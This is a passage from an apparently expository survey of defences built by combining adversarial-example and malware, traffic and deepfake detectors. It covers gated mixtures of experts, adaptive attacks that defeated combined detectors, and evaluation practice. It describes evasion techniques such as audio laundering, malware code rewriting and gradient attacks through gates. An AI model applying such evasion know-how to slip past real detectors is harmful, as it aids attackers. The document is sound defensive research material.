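The experts can stay frozen while the gate trains, as in the driving system. They then stay as their developers tested them, and their strengths and weaknesses remain fixed while the gate learns them. In *Divided We Fall*, the gate and all the experts train together, and the attacks used in training are computed from gradients through the whole mixture, including the gate. Joint training lets the experts adapt to one another, but testing an expert on its own beforehand is then a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards.

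### What the gate receives

In *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification*, the gate receives the same description of a program file as the experts. The gate in the driving system instead receives features that the experts have already computed. Taking these features from an early, middle or late layer made almost no difference, with mAP between 58.78% and 58.95%. The gate's size mattered just as little, and a single-layer gate reached 58.79%.

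A gate could also receive only the detectors' scores. The scores would show that the detectors disagree, but little about which kind of input produced the disagreement. In the ENAD experiments, flexible models that received only the scores never beat the logistic regression on known attacks, which suggests that a gate needs more than the scores to be worth adding.

Sometimes a gate needs information beyond the input itself to decide which detector to trust. *MalMoE* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from network monitoring. One of its experts relies on how many connections each computer has. In the daytime, an attacking computer stands out because it has so many. Early in the morning all traffic is lighter, and the attacker's count can fall within the range of a harmless computer in the daytime. The features of a single connection don't show that the expert has become unreliable,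 but an average over all current traffic does, because it shows that the network is unusually quiet. The gate therefore receives this average along with the connection's features.

### Keeping every expert in use

*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains gate collapse as a feedback loop. Because a network starts from random values, the gate gives some experts more weight before it has learned anything. Those experts receive stronger corrections and improve faster, so the gate gives them still more weight. An expert that starts with very little weight may never receive a useful correction. Freezing the experts stops low-weight ones from falling behind, but the driving system's gate still collapsed onto one expert.

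The usual remedy is to add a balance penalty to the training loss. For each expert, the penalty starts from its average gate weight over a batch of inputs, Pᵢ. The entropy penalty is

penalty = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

With N experts, the entropy penalty is lowest, at −ln N, when every expert has the same average weight, and highest, at 0, when one expert has all the weight. A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the average weights are from an even split. Pavlitska and colleagues show that it differs from the entropy penalty only by a constant, so both should push the gate in the same direction. The importance penalty instead grows with the spread between the experts' total weights.

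These penalties apply to the batch as a whole. If a gate sends every daytime image to one expert and every night-time image to the other, and the batch contains equal numbers of each, each expert's average weight is 0.5 and the penalty is at its minimum. A sample-wise penalty computes the entropy separately for each image, so it discourages such confident choices. It reaches its minimum only when the gate gives every expert equal weight on every image, which is the same as averaging the experts. A stronger sample-wise penalty therefore makes the gate less selective and brings it closer to a plain average.

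In the driving system, the sample-wise penalty worked best, with an mAP of 58.95% compared with 58.48% for no penalty. The other penalties gave between 58.48% and 58.53%. The KL penalty gave the same results as no penalty, to the last digit, on every group of images, but the entropy penalty, which is mathematically equivalent to the KL penalty, gave slightly different results. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are therefore not worth interpreting.

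Pavlitska and colleagues tested balance penalties under attack. Their experts are blocks of layers inside one image classifier, and the gate selects one or a few of them for each image. The switch loss, a penalty common in large language models, did not prevent collapse with or without adversarial training. The entropy penalty kept more experts in use and usually gave higher robust accuracy. Unexpectedly, when Pavlitska and colleagues bypassed the gate and sent every image to one fixed expert, some experts trained with the switch loss were more robust than the whole mixture, probably because the collapsed gate had concentrated the adversarial training on a few experts. The best reached about 25% robust accuracy, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary network with the same adversarial training.

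Developers can also prevent collapse by adding random noise to the gate's raw numbers during training, dividing them by a constant to make the weights less extreme, or limiting how many inputs one expert may take. All of these methods spread the work more evenly, which isn't always right for a set of specialists. If one of four detectors recognises an attack that makes up 5% of the training data, an even split would give that detector 25% of the total weight.

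In all eight versions of the driving system tested, the gated mixture beat a standard ensemble of the same two experts, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points of mAP. However, in seven of the eight, a single network trained on daytime and night-time images together did better still, with half as many parameters.

### MalMoE: two views of network traffic

Most network traffic is now encrypted, so a monitoring system can't inspect its contents. It can still record statistics, such as the number of bytes and packets, for each flow (the traffic of one connection between two addresses). MalMoE turns these records into a graph, with addresses as nodes and flows as edges, and labels each flow as malicious or benign.

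The difficulty is drift, a change in the data after training. Tan and colleagues measured traffic on a backbone network for almost eight days. A 30-second window had up to four times as many flows in the afternoon as before dawn, and up to three times as many bytes per packet.

Both experts receive the flow's own statistics, but they use different features for the addresses at its two ends. The average-traffic expert uses the mean statistics of all flows at an address, which stay fairly stable when the number of flows changes. The degree expert uses the number of neighbours an address has, which stays fairly stable when congestion changes the size or speed of the flows.

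Tan and colleagues tested both experts on a synthetic data set in which half the flows were malicious. They simulated one kind of drift by shifting the flow statistics and adding noise to them, and the other by deleting flows at random. The table gives accuracy (%). In all but the last column, the experts and the single model trained without simulated drift.

| System | No drift | Statistics drift | Number of flows drifts | Both drift | Overall | Overall, with drift in training |
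|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-traffic expert | 97.0 | 58.8 | 86.6 | 61.9 | 76.1 | 91.7 |
| Degree expert | 98.2 | 96.4 | 61.2 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| One model with both descriptions | 98.4 | 91.2 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 94.4 |
| Both experts with the gate | 98.7 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 71.9 | 89.1 | 95.0 |

The two experts fail under different kinds of drift, so the gate can choose the reliable one when only one kind occurs. When both kinds occur together, neither expert is reliable, and the gate is slightly less accurate than the single model.

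MalMoE uses a hard gate, which picks one expert per flow. The gate's training label for each flow is the expert with the lower loss. If the average-traffic expert gives a malicious flow a probability of 0.8 of being malicious and the degree expert gives it 0.3, their losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20, so the label is the average-traffic expert. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, both experts would be right at a threshold of 0.5 and the choice would make no difference. Tan and colleagues exclude such flows from the gate's training, along with those that both experts get wrong, so the gate learns only from flows on which the experts disagree.

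Two good experts seldom disagree on ordinary training data, which makes it harder to train the gate. Tan and colleagues therefore train the experts first, with moderate simulated drift, and then the gate, with drift meant to be stronger so that the experts disagree more often. The gate picked the better expert 84.2% of the time with this method, 79.0% when they trained it without simulated drift, and 83.3% when they trained it together with the experts.

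Leaving out the average over all traffic reduced the gate's accuracy from 84.2% to 81.7%, and the accuracy of the final labels from 95.0% to 94.7%. The wider context therefore helped only a little in this test.

When a weighted sum replaced the hard choice, the final accuracy fell only to 93.7%, but the expert with the larger weight was the better one just 24.3% of the time, far less often than if the gate had guessed. The weighted sum combined the experts' internal activations instead of their scores. The degree expert's activations were much larger, so it could still have a large influence despite the tiny weights the gate gave it. This result is a reason to avoid weighting quantities on different scales, but it does not show that a soft gate would fail with comparable scores, like those in the worked example.

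The table also shows that most of the resistance to drift comes from the training data rather than the gate. When both systems trained with drift, the mixture leads the single model by 0.6 points. Without drift in the experts' training, it leads by 4.6 points, but that comparison is uneven because the gate had still trained on simulated drift. Tan and colleagues also report that MalMoE is at least 24 points more accurate under drift than four earlier systems, but those systems differ from it in much more than the gate.

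A test on real traffic is more encouraging. Tan and colleagues trained on two and a half minutes of traffic from 15:00 and tested on the next 48 hours, comparing MalMoE with E-GraphSAGE, an earlier system that works much like the average-traffic expert alone. They measured F1, which is high only if a system finds most malicious flows and most of the flows it flags are malicious. E-GraphSAGE did worst at 03:00 on both nights, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.84, while MalMoE scored 0.89 and 0.93. An automatic tool supplied the labels, so both systems were partly learning to imitate it.

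None of these experiments tested deliberate evasion, in which an attacker shapes traffic to mislead the gate or the experts. The drift was either natural or random.

### Synthetic speech: attention over three detectors

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest that came closer to realistic conditions. Teams submitted detectors of machine-generated speech but never received the test recordings, which came from 21 sources of real speech and 13 speech generators. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round.

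*Attention-based Mixture of Experts for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, a gated mixture of three existing kinds of detector. All three work on spectrograms, which are pictures of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Two have different architectures but both use the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The third has the same architecture as one of these but uses a linear scale. All three learned from the same pooled data, so any specialisation has to come from their design.

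Each expert condenses a four-second clip into a list of numbers, which the system reduces to 32 numbers. The gate is a small transformer whose attention mechanism relates each expert's list to the other two, so A's weight also depends on what B and C extracted from the clip. The gate outputs one raw number per expert, and softmax turns these into weights. Each expert has a raw score for "real" and another for "fake". The system multiplies both scores by the expert's weight, adds up each class across the experts, and converts the two totals into probabilities. With only two classes, the difference between an expert's two scores is its log-odds, so the calculation is the same as in the worked example.

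Negroni and colleagues first trained each expert alone, then trained the experts and the gate together to predict the correct label. They compared the attention gate with their earlier gate, which joined the experts' lists end to end. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Across seven collections of speech, the attention gate lowered this rate from 9.08% to 7.35%. With an older set of four experts, each initially trained on a different collection, the reduction was smaller, from 8.77% to 8.36%.

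The four older experts had equal error rates between 21.8% and 38.2% on their own. Some of the drop to 8.36% probably comes from the joint training rather than the gating, because experts that had each learned from one collection could then learn from all four.

Negroni and colleagues also argue that experts with varied architectures generalise better than experts trained on separate collections. The evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed. The equal error rate fell from 29.9% to 17.3% on ASVspoof 2021, but rose from 4.5% to 6.5% and from 15.3% to 17.7% on the other two unfamiliar collections.

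The challenge had three tasks. The first used unaltered synthetic speech, and the second used synthetic speech that the organisers had compressed, resampled or otherwise processed. For the third, they "laundered" the recordings to evade detection by adding car noise, adding reverberation, playing them through a loudspeaker and re-recording them, or doing all three. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real recordings passed, so guessing gives 50%. Teams could follow the public score during the contest, but the private score, based on more sources, decided the ranking.

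| Synthetic speech | Balanced accuracy, public | Balanced accuracy, private | Fakes caught, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.6% | 87% | 79% |
| Processed | 82.2% | 80% | 67% |
| Laundered | 64.5% | 66% | 39% |

On unaltered speech, the mixture's public score was 1.9 points higher than that of its best single expert, which scored 87.7%. Negroni and colleagues don't report a score for a plain average of the three experts, so the gain might come from combining them rather than from the gate. They also set the detection threshold to maximise the public score, which slightly favours the public figures.

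Laundering was deliberate evasion. Trapeznikov and colleagues chose the methods that most reduced the detection rate of their own benchmark detectors. Re-recording alone lowered the winner's balanced accuracy to 62%, and all three methods together lowered it to 58%. Neither re-recording nor the combination requires any knowledge of machine learning. Negroni and colleagues had added noise to their training data, but apparently not the kinds of distortion that would have prepared the system for laundering.

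The laundering was not adaptive, however, because the organisers did not design it against the winning mixture. One collection in the earlier tests, ASVspoof 5, includes some adversarial attacks, but Negroni and colleagues give no separate result for them. An attacker who adjusted recordings using the mixture's outputs could fool it at least as often as the laundering did, which was 61% of the time.

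### Malware: one gate or three?

*A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* addresses whether a system with several tasks needs a separate gate for each. Its mixtures predict whether a Windows program is malicious, which of 20 malware families it belongs to, and whether it is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted to hide its code. The data set contains 26,400 malicious and 40,000 harmless files.

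The study compares three mixtures, each with three experts. Two have a single gate, one with identical experts and the other with experts of different architectures. The third, the multi-gate mixture, has identical experts and three gates, so it can weight the experts differently for identifying a file's family than for recognising packing. Packing shows up in the structure of a file, while the family depends more on the text and system functions inside it. With a single gate, a correction that helps one task can harm another.

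In the multi-gate mixture, each gate combines the experts' internal features and passes the result to another small network, which makes the decision. The experts supply features rather than their own attack scores, so this mixture is closer to expert layers within one network than to a gate over complete detectors.

The study tested robustness on 1,392 malicious files altered with PyMetaEngine. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool as rewriting a program's code without changing its malicious behaviour. The table gives the share of files for which all three decisions were correct, averaged over five training runs. The mixtures received either 2,381 computed features of each file or just its first 1,024 bytes.

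| Mixture | Features, ordinary files | Features, altered files | Raw bytes, ordinary files | Raw bytes, altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical experts, one gate | 94.66% | 86.35% | 95.76% | 93.47% |
| Different experts, one gate | 94.25% | 85.77% | 95.85% | 94.87% |
| Multi-gate | 96.70% | 93.42% | 94.78% | 93.12% |

With computed features, the multi-gate mixture did best on altered files, and even its worst run, at 92.95%, beat the best run of either single-gate mixture. With raw bytes the order reversed, and the mixture of different experts did best at 94.87%, the highest result on altered files in the study. The choice of input mattered at least as much as the number of gates. One possible explanation is that the first 1,024 bytes of a Windows program are largely headers, which a tool that rewrites code may leave mostly intact.

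The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates. The single-gate mixtures used versions of the 1991 loss functions, while the multi-gate mixture used a different loss. With computed features, the multi-gate mixture could also train for up to 600 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the others.

The feature-based test was also easier because the training data included 853 files altered with the same tool, while the raw-byte mixtures had no altered files in training. The study chose 853 by comparing results for several numbers on the same 1,392 test files, so the feature-based figures may be somewhat optimistic.

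The study defines "attack success rate" as the share of files with any wrong decision. The rate was 6.58% for the multi-gate mixture with features, and most of these errors were wrong family names. All three feature-based mixtures still recognised more than 99% of the altered files as malicious. On average, the multi-gate mixture let about two of the 1,392 files pass as harmless, and the single-gate mixtures let six or seven pass. The attack therefore almost never got malware past any of the three mixtures, and the differences between them were tiny.

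The study tested a real evasion technique, since malware authors do rewrite their code to escape detection. But it describes no search for alterations that would fool a particular mixture, so the attacker was not adaptive. It also did not compare the mixtures with a single network or a plain average of the experts. The results can therefore help in choosing between gated designs, but they do not show that any gate improved on a fixed rule.

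## Does the combination hold against an attacker who knows all its parts?

The papers on the traffic, speech and malware systems report no tests against an adaptive attacker. Most of the evidence on such attackers comes from combinations without a trained gate, and most of those combinations failed. The results still matter for gated systems, because no choice of gate weights will catch an input that every detector scores low.

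Combining detectors should help because an attack has to fool the classifier and get past every detector at once, so each added detector rules out some inputs that would otherwise have worked. Granese and colleagues expected this to make adaptive attacks computationally demanding, perhaps prohibitively so. But the earlier calculation, in which only one attack in a thousand gets past three independent detectors, assumes that attacks are made without regard to the detectors. An adaptive attacker searches for an input that gets past them, and can use their gradients to guide the search.

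An attacker who knows all the parts can succeed only if some input within the budget fools them all at once. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values to adjust, and three detectors add only three conditions to satisfy. The redundancy argument therefore depends on attacks on one detector not transferring to the others, since the extra detectors add little if they do. Even if attacks don't transfer, one aimed at all the detectors together may still succeed.

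### Three combinations that failed

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them. They took 100 test images from each collection, excluded those the classifier already got wrong, and measured how much the attack had to change the rest. They calculated this distortion as the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, scaled from 0 to 1. If a combination were much stronger than its parts, the attack would need much more distortion or would fail.

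One combination was an early version of feature squeezing that used two copies of the image, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. Another used a general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the classes, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. The third joined three detectors that different teams developed separately, and raised an alarm if any of them did.

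The attack defeated all three. The table gives the average distortion it needed.

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The combinations did make the attack harder. He and colleagues describe all the distortions as small, which is more convincing for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.18 changes each colour value by less than one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a distortion of 4.76 changes each pixel by about 17% of the range from black to white, which a person would notice even if the digit stayed readable.

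On CIFAR-10, the attack on the whole squeezing detector needed less distortion than the attack on colour reduction alone. An image that passes the whole detector will nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. A search gives only an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs. The detector also rated the altered images as less suspicious on average than the unaltered originals, with mean squeezing scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively.

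The specialists did no better. For each digit, the attack chose a random wrong label and made the general classifier and every relevant specialist predict it. The defence treats such unanimous agreement as its strongest evidence that an image is genuine.

He et al. suspected that the three detectors failed because of transfer. The first detector was a network trained to tell normal images from adversarial ones, and the second did the same using the classifier's inner layers. The third measured how densely the activations of normal images cluster around those of a given image in the last hidden layer. The table gives the share of images made to evade one detector that also evaded each of the others.

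| Images made to evade | Evaded the image network | Evaded the inner-layer network | Evaded the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector added little, because at least 92% of the images made against either of the others also passed it. Only about 20% of the images made against the density detector passed the others, and about half of those made against one of the two networks passed the other. The joint attack still fooled all three detectors with a change too small to see. Low transfer between detectors is therefore weak evidence that a combination is safe, because it measures only attacks aimed at one detector at a time.

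These detectors date from 2017, and their developers had not trained them against adaptive attacks. The results don't rule out that stronger detectors, combined in a better way, would withstand such attacks.

### The minimax aggregator under direct attack

Granese and colleagues also tested their 2023 minimax aggregator, which combines four small detectors, against attacks aimed at the detectors as well as the classifier. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the aggregator's AUROC fell from 82.3% to 45.3% when the attacks targeted one detector at a time, and to 40.2% when they targeted all four together. The small difference suggests that attacks on one detector already transferred well to the others, as one would expect, since all four receive the same class scores.

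At a much larger budget of 0.25, the AUROC fell from 95.9% to 36.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the attacked images tended to look less suspicious than the harmless ones.

Granese and colleagues then retrained the four detectors on examples of these adaptive attacks. At the same budget of 0.25, the single detectors reached AUROCs between 26.3% and 36.2%, and the aggregator reached 54.6%. This supports their claim that the aggregator does more than copy its best member. But at 54.6%, the aggregator is close to useless as a defence. It would have to flag 73% of harmless images to catch 95% of attacks.

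As in the earlier tests, the aggregator had to flag every altered copy of an image, so the figure applies to an attacker who makes up to twelve copies and submits the least suspicious one. A single copy picked at random would be easier to catch. However, the paper doesn't state whether the attacks were recomputed against the retrained detectors. If they weren't, an attacker who recomputed them might lower the figure further.

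The results also depended heavily on how strongly the attack was set to target the detectors relative to the classifier. In the attack on all four original detectors at a budget of 0.25, the weakest of the four settings tried gave 36.5% and the strongest gave 65.4%. If Granese and colleagues had tried only the strongest setting, the aggregator would have looked far more robust.

They reply that an attacker would need complete access to every detector and up-to-date knowledge of which ones are in use, since the defender can always add another. This may well slow down real attackers, but it relies on keeping the detectors secret and gives no protection against an attacker who has found out what they are.

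### Malware and mixtures of attacks

*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) combines methods in both the defence and the attack. The defence is an ensemble of neural networks that recognise Android malware, combined using the same set of weights for every file. The attacker runs several attacks on each file and keeps the result that most increases the ensemble's loss. A stronger version repeats this for up to five rounds, starting each round from the previous result.

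They compared two ensembles with an undefended network and a single hardened network. The hardened network and both ensembles trained on a mixture of four attacks. To make one ensemble more varied, its member networks also trained on different attacks. The table gives the percentage of 800 malware files that each system still recognised. Drebin and Androzoo are two collections of Android apps. The additional attack in the last row for each collection makes malware resemble typical harmless apps.

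| Collection and attack | Undefended network | Single hardened network | Ensemble | Varied ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no attack | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Drebin, best of four attacks | 0.0 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 79.6 |
| Drebin, repeated | 0.0 | 65.1 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
| Drebin, repeated, with the additional attack | 0.0 | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| Androzoo, no attack | 97.8 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
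| Androzoo, best of four attacks | 22.6 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Androzoo, repeated | 22.6 | 29.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 |
| Androzoo, repeated, with the additional attack | 0.6 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

Against the strongest mixture of attacks, both ensembles missed about half the malware or more. They did worse than the single hardened network on Drebin but better on Androzoo, so combining networks had no consistent effect. Adversarial training, which all three hardened systems shared, made a larger and more reliable difference on Drebin. The ensembles looked better against weaker attacks. When the attacker ran the four attacks only once, the varied ensemble beat the single hardened network on both collections.

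Li and Li offer a mathematical reason for the mixed results. If the members' errors don't tend to cancel out, the ensemble's squared error can't be lower than its best member's squared error divided by the number of members. If the members are weak, the ensemble's squared error has no upper limit. A combination can therefore improve on members that are already robust, but it can't be relied on to make up for fragile ones.

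Li and Li also attacked a combination whose parts they did not know: VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through more than 70 antivirus scanners. Before the attack, at least 24 scanners flagged about 99% of the malware files. Li and Li altered the files to fool their own varied ensemble, then submitted them to VirusTotal. Most of the altered files triggered fewer than 25 scanners, but none got past all of them. The verdicts of Kaspersky's scanner hardly changed, while McAfee's and Symantec's scanners missed many more files. The large and varied set of detectors kept some value against an attacker who had not targeted any of them.

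However, some of the altered files may not have been working malware. Li and Li tested ten of them in an emulator, along with their originals. Two didn't run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran after alteration, two installed but failed to run, and three couldn't be installed. An attacker who had to keep every file working would have fewer changes available, so the table may overstate the threat.

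### Why claims of strong detection need checking

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt claims of robust detection, even if these failures reflect poor choices of detector. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, build a robust classifier from it. Since robust classifiers have been very hard to build, robust detectors should be hard to build too.

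Suppose a classifier and its detector are robust at distance ε around an image x. This means that the detector accepts x, the classifier labels x correctly, and for every image within ε of x, either the detector raises an alarm or the classifier's label is correct. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, z. The new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image.

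The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of z, and so at most ε from x. The detector has accepted that image, so its label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 and never raises an alarm.

Nobody could run this classifier, because with ε/2 set to 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 settings, which gives a CIFAR-10 image up to 17³⁰⁷² candidates. The construction is still useful for checking published claims. If a paper reported a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust at 16/255 on 90% of images, that would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71%.

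Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The claims could still be true, because such a classifier could exist but be too slow to use. But the developers presumably didn't mean to claim such a breakthrough, and the more likely explanation is that they tested their detectors too weakly.

The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it covers averages, votes and gated mixtures too. It applies only to claims about every possible change within the budget. For example, *VoteAlign*'s high detection rate was measured on attacks that ignored the detector, so it doesn't imply a robust classifier.

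### Choosing a defence at random

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for combining defences. For each input, the defender randomly picks one of several complete defences, or a small group of them that votes. The attacker may know every defence and the odds of each choice, but can't know which defence or group will handle a given input.

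Suppose defence A keeps 70% accuracy against attack 1 and 20% against attack 2, while defence B keeps 30% and 60%. A defender who always uses A can count on only 20%, because the attacker will choose attack 2. Always using B guarantees 30%. If the defender uses A with probability p, the expected accuracy is

against attack 1: 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p

against attack 2: 20p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 40p

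Both are 45% at p = 0.375. The attacker then gains nothing by preferring one attack, and the defender is guaranteed 15 points more than with either defence alone. Equal odds would guarantee only 40%. With more defences and attacks, the calculation becomes a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly.

The guarantee holds only for the attacks included in the calculation. Suppose the attacker finds a third attack, aimed at both defences together, which leaves A with 25% accuracy and B with 35%. At the old odds, accuracy drops to about 31%. If the defender recalculates and cuts the use of A to 10% of the time, the guarantee rises only to 34%.

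Mahmood and colleagues first measured whether attacks transfer between modern defences, and found that they often did not. Two adversarially trained networks correctly labelled more than 99% of the images made to fool a defence that applies one random transformation to each image. Transfer was much higher between related defences. The one-transformation defence correctly labelled only 18.6% of the images made to fool a version with ten transformations.

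For CIFAR-10, they computed the odds from eight defences and 64 attacks, eight on single defences and 56 on pairs, with a budget of about 8/255. The best version also raised an alarm when no single label got the most votes from the voting defences. Its robust accuracy was 88%, compared with 70% for the best single defence, a network trained using synthetic images. Clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy rose by 27 points.

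Much of the gain came from the alarm. Mahmood and colleagues count an attacked image as handled correctly if the system labels it correctly or flags it, and the single defence had no way to flag anything. On Tiny ImageNet, they report that the average of clean and robust accuracy was 47.25% for the best single defence, 49.30% for the best random mixture without an alarm, and 56.60% for the best with one. Optimising the odds also mattered, because equal odds give weak defences too much influence. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture with equal odds averaged 77.25%, below the 83.15% of the best single defence.

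The attacker in those tests used one attack for all images. Mahmood and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the odds and picked the most damaging available attack for each image. After they recalculated the odds for this attacker, the best random mixture averaged 76% on CIFAR-10 and 46.75% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 57.55% and 38.05% for the best mixtures with equal odds.

They left single defences out of this comparison, arguing that developers don't usually design or test them for such an attacker. The omission matters because both results are below the best single defence's score in the easier test. That defence would probably also lose accuracy against the stronger attacker, but these figures don't show whether it would still score higher.

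The joint attacks targeted only two defences at a time, even when up to eight voted. According to Mahmood and colleagues, their joint attack takes a lot of computation and works poorly against more than two defences. That could mean that large, varied groups are hard to fool, or that researchers need a better attack. One reason not to assume the first explanation is that He and colleagues defeated three detectors together.

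A gate always gives the same weights for the same input, so an attacker with a copy of the gate can calculate them in advance. Choosing a defence at random removes that advantage, but it also makes answers less predictable for ordinary users. If the attacker can resubmit an image that failed, the next random choice may select a defence that the image fools.

### What a sound test needs

For a gated mixture, the attack has to use gradients through the gate. If S is the combined score, sᵢ the score of detector i, gᵢ its raw number from the gate and wᵢ its weight, then

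∇ₓS = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ₓsᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − S) ∇ₓgᵢ

The left-hand sum is the effect of changing the detectors' scores, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changing the weights. A test that treats the weights as constants drops the right-hand sum, so it would overlook attacks that work only by shifting the weights.

Testing a hard gate needs extra care because its choice jumps from one expert to another, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack can fail for that reason alone. He and colleagues had the same problem with the rounding step in colour reduction. They calculated gradients without that step, then checked the finished images against the complete defence. A tester can also use attacks that need no gradients.

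AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used by RobustBench, addresses badly tuned attacks, another common weakness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes it as two versions of PGD with no settings to adjust, an existing attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because some of the attacks fail badly on certain classifiers. In the paper's tests, at least one always worked well.

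Testing with AutoAttack alone is not enough, especially for a detector, because AutoAttack targets the classifier and is not designed to evade detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at 8/255. Results against AutoAttack can therefore be misleading. At the same budget, the minimax aggregator had an AUROC of 75.7% against a version of AutoAttack adapted to its test, but 40.2% against attacks aimed at its detectors. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, also invite adaptive attacks on the models they list, particularly where there are signs that AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

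Two simpler checks can reveal a faulty attack. A many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack with the same budget, because it has more chances to find a harmful change. If the one-step attack does more damage, the many-step attack is probably stuck, and the defence may only be hiding useful gradients. The tests by Mądry and colleagues pass this check, since their network's accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose.

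The same attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero, as AutoAttack does for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench. If the undefended network keeps much of its accuracy, the attack is too weak to test the defended one.

Li and Li's results pass this check on Drebin, where every mixture of attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. On Androzoo, the four-attack mixture left it with 22.6%, even after repeated rounds. One of the many-step attacks in that mixture was also weaker than FGSM, leaving the undefended network with 50.3% accuracy compared with 37.8%. The varied ensemble's 72.8% against the repeated mixture on Androzoo is therefore probably too high. Adding the attack that imitates harmless apps reduced the undefended network to 0.6% and the varied ensemble to 30.1%.

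## What if each expert is a classifier trained against a different attack?

On one of Li and Li's two malware collections, adversarial training protected the networks far more than combining them did. A mixture of experts can use both methods. Each expert is then a complete classifier trained against a different kind of attack, and the gate gives more weight to the expert that suits the input.

### Why one hardened network is not enough

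Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could submit:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example up to 8/255 to each colour value. Developers can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by running an attack such as PGD on the current network at every training step and training on the result. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to each training step, so the method is slow.

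The network learns to resist the changes in Δ, but it only partly resists others. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million parameters, using a different budget for each. They attacked every copy at every budget with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10.

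| Budget in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

In almost every column, the best network is the one trained with that budget. Training at 8/255 costs 11 points of clean accuracy.

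Robustness carries over even less between different kinds of limit. The limit used so far, called ℓ∞, caps the change to each colour value. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 16.4% correctly under both an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack.

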